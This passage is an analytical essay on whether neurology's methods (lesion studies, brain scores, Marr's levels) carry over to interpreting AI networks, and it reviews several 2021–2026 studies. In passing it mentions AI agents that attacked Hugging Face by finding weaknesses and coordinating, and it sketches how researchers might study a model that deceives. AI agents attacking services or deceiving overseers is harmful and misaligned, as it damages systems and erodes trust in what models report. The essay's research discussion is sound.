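Most strokes damage the area supplied by a particular blood vessel, so the layout of the vessels affects which combinations of symptoms doctors see. The middle cerebral artery supplies most of the brain's main language areas. Its upper branches reach the frontal lobe, including Broca's area, and its lower branches reach much of the temporal lobe, including Wernicke's area. A clot may block one set and spare the other. The classic types of aphasia therefore partly reflect the blood supply. If the arteries ran differently, doctors might have named other types, even if the brain processed language the same way.

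The classic types of aphasia, such as Broca's and Wernicke's, partly reflect which brain areas share an artery and are therefore damaged together in a stroke. A network has no arteries, so even one organised like a brain need not show these types when researchers set some of its weights to zero. The Stanford team's failure to find them in damaged models is therefore weaker evidence against a similarity than it first appears. The team also compared individual symptoms, which avoids this problem.

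Researchers who choose their own ablations avoid the bias that blood vessels create, but they can introduce another if they search until they find damage that gives the result they want. To avoid this, they can choose the ablations before they see any results, or at random.

### Recovery and development

A neurologist can learn from how a patient's symptoms change over months. A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so an examiner has no recovery to observe. But the developer may replace the model or change its instructions between tests, so the examiner needs to record which version they tested.

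Developers can save copies of a network throughout training and use them to find out when an ability or a fault first appeared, which provides some of the history that the network's fixed weights don't. A neurologist can't go back and examine an adult patient as a child. Some researchers call this approach to studying networks developmental interpretability. They give the example of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in its prompt. An influential study argued that these heads explain most of a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, but it did not explain why training produces them. Saved copies could help explain this, though developers of commercial models seldom share them.

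### When nothing is broken

The most serious difference is that neurologists mostly study patients who have lost an ability, whereas a network may behave badly because it learned exactly what its training rewarded.

He and colleagues describe image-recognition networks that rely on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Such a network might label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. An examiner could record a deficit in recognising shapes but would find no damaged part. The network relies on texture because texture was a good enough guide to the right answers in training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also didn't lack ability, since they found weaknesses and worked together very effectively.

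Neurologists sometimes see patients who have gained a new behaviour rather than lost an ability. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively after starting a drug that imitates dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. Their doctor can investigate this without finding a new lesion, by asking when the gambling began and comparing that date with the date of the prescription. The doctor may then lower the dose, which often helps.

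The equivalent for an AI system is to find out what training rewarded, train a copy without the suspected reward, and see whether the behaviour disappears. This would test the cause well, but usually only the developer can do it. It is also closer to an ordinary controlled experiment than to a method from neurology.

### Do brains and networks have similar features?

If brains and networks developed similar internal features, concepts from the study of brains would at least describe something real in a network. Researchers usually test for this similarity by showing both the same pictures or sentences and fitting a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's activations. But the network can predict brain activity well and still have features the brain lacks. Suppose a network has 100 independent features and a brain has 20 of them. The network could predict the brain perfectly,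 even though the brain could predict only a fifth of the network's features.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026 that tested predictions in both directions. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, along with 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente* (2026) reports that they recorded from 288 sites in two macaques' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

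The networks predicted the neurons' responses fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features much less well. Recordings from each monkey predicted the other's, so noisy recordings alone didn't cause the imbalance. Larger networks predicted the neurons better but were harder to predict from them. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*, Kar says the findings suggest that these systems partly use strategies the brain may not use.

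The word "may" matters because 288 sites are a tiny sample of the cortex, and features missing from them could exist elsewhere in the brain. But the features that the monkeys' neurons could predict were also better predictors of human behaviour, which suggests that the distinction between shared and unshared features is real. If so, a test designed for people could miss the features that cause a network's least human mistakes.

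Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to reduce the imbalance in one type of vision network. They broke the activations down into patterns, ranked them by how much of the variation each explained, and used training to change how steeply the shares fell:

share of pattern i ∝ 1 / i^α

When α is 1, the tenth pattern explains a tenth as much variation as the first. When α is 1.5, it explains about a thirtieth as much, so the activations depend mostly on a few patterns. In the networks with the highest values of α, neurons explained 29% of the variation in the network's features, compared with 12% in the original network.

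The cost was a worse prediction of the neurons. The team combined the two directions in one score:

score = 2FR / (F + R)

F is the percentage of variation that the network explains in the neurons, and R is the percentage that the neurons explain in the network. The score rose from about 20% to 31%. Putting these rounded figures into the formula gives a fall in F from about 60% to 33%. The 60% figure is sensitive to rounding, but the fall seems larger than the "modest" one the paper describes.

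The networks may also have become simpler rather than more brain-like. Earlier work had found an α of about 1 in the visual cortex, yet the neurons predicted the networks best when α was above 1.2. A network that relies on fewer patterns should be easier to predict from a small sample of neurons, whether or not it works like a brain.

### Brain scores for language models

A model's brain score measures how well its activations predict brain activity. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models on three sets of recordings. In one set, GPT-2 XL accounted for all the variation that wasn't noise. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain's language system might also be optimised to predict the next word.

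Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the recordings and found that most of that result could be explained by how the 2021 study had split its data. People had read passages of three or four sentences, with a brain scan after each sentence. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans from the same passage tend to be similar. The study had assigned individual sentences to the training and test sets at random. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage were in the training set, a formula could predict the scan for sentence 2 just from knowing that all three came from the same passage.

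Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features that contained only this information and nothing about language. These features predicted brain activity better than GPT-2 XL did, and accounted for 81.5% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers kept each passage entirely in either the training set or the test set, the layers that had scored worst tended to score best. Most of the remaining score came from sentence length, position in the passage and fixed vectors for individual words. Word meanings in context and sentence structure added a little.

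Parra (2025) partly answers this criticism in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, which compares language models with transformers trained on proteins. The match with the brain disappeared in the protein models, so a good score seems to require training on human language. But a language model can recognise that two sentences are about the same topic, and a protein model presumably can't, so the comparison answers the criticism only if all the sentences from a passage stay together.

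Parra also found that scores fell when he removed information about word order, and takes this to mean that sentence structure matters. But he averaged each next-word model's activations over a whole sentence, and the average of the position information depends on the sentence's length. Some of the drop could therefore come from losing sentence length, one of the simple features in Feghhi and colleagues' explanation.

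*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) gives a stronger reply, from an experiment that trained models to match brain activity less well while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models, as we would expect if the match depended on something useful for language. But the training might also have removed useful information that has nothing to do with the brain.

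In a larger analysis, Hadidi, Feghhi and Song concede that many studies of brain scores avoid the problem with random assignment. But a sound score can still be weak evidence of how a model works. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither how surprising the words were nor how compactly a layer represented them explained which layers predicted best. The study concludes that the match is more robust than previously thought, but less informative about shared mechanisms.

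Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied stricter controls to three other sets of recordings. One control shifted the model's activations in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. None of the results for language models held up under all the controls. In one dataset, however, comparisons between different people's brain activity also failed Jia's test for similarity, so the test may be too strict or the data too noisy to reveal a real similarity there.

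### Marr's three levels

The case for transfer doesn't have to depend on brains and networks having similar features. He et al. base theirs on three levels of explanation proposed by the vision scientist David Marr, and use a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might add the last digits first and carry when the sum reaches ten. At the implementation level, gears or electronic circuits carry out those steps. Someone can study the first two levels without knowing what the register is made of, so methods for studying those levels could work on both brains and networks.

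He and colleagues apply this to deception. At the computational level, a researcher would define what counts as deception and vary the prompts and training data to see when a model deceives. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and how it combines this with whatever leads it to say something else. At the implementation level, they would look for the attention heads and neurons involved. He and colleagues think AI researchers have concentrated too much on the implementation level, and their advice to study the behaviour carefully first is sensible.

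It can be hard to identify an algorithm from behaviour because several often fit. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer to 36 + 59 as someone who carries the 1, but seemed to reach it differently. The levels of task and method can also be hard to separate. We could say that a texture-based network recognises objects by an unusual method, or that it performs a different task, recognising textures. He et al. accept both descriptions.

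The argument also supports borrowing from psychology more than from neurology. Locating a lesion is a task at the level of implementation, where brains and networks differ most. A neurologist's skill at varying a task until the patient fails should transfer better than their knowledge of where the damage is likely to be.

### Are brains easier to interpret?

Some people in online forums argue that brains are easier to interpret than networks because the brain's modules are stable. There is some evidence for this. Areas that respond especially to faces or language appear in roughly the same places in different people, so researchers can build on one another's work for decades. He and colleagues suggest that the way brains learn may contribute to these stable modules. If each synapse changes mainly in response to nearby activity, the brain may form more distinct modules than a network whose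 training adjusts all the weights to reduce one overall error.

Knowing that a function has a stable location doesn't explain how it works, just as knowing where Broca's area is doesn't explain how anyone forms a sentence. Brain modules may also be less distinct than they seem, because recordings from mice show information about many aspects of a task across much of the brain, and a neuron's role can change from one task to another. Researchers have full access to a neural network's activations and can change them to test an idea.

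Which side is right depends on what we want to know. Stable modules make it easier to work out where a brain is damaged, which is what a neurologist needs. But if we want to know how a system produces an answer, being able to intervene in a network probably helps more than having a reliable map of a brain.

### Conditions for transfer

A neurological method is most likely to work on an AI system when:

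- It doesn't depend on anatomy that people share, or researchers have mapped the particular model they are studying.
- They compare the model with an earlier or otherwise similar version of itself, and not only with healthy people.
- The problem is a lost or missing ability. If the model learned the unwanted behaviour in training, they also need to investigate what the training rewarded.
- The method has already found known faults of a similar kind in similar networks.
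- They can change the suspected cause and correctly predict what the model will do with new inputs.
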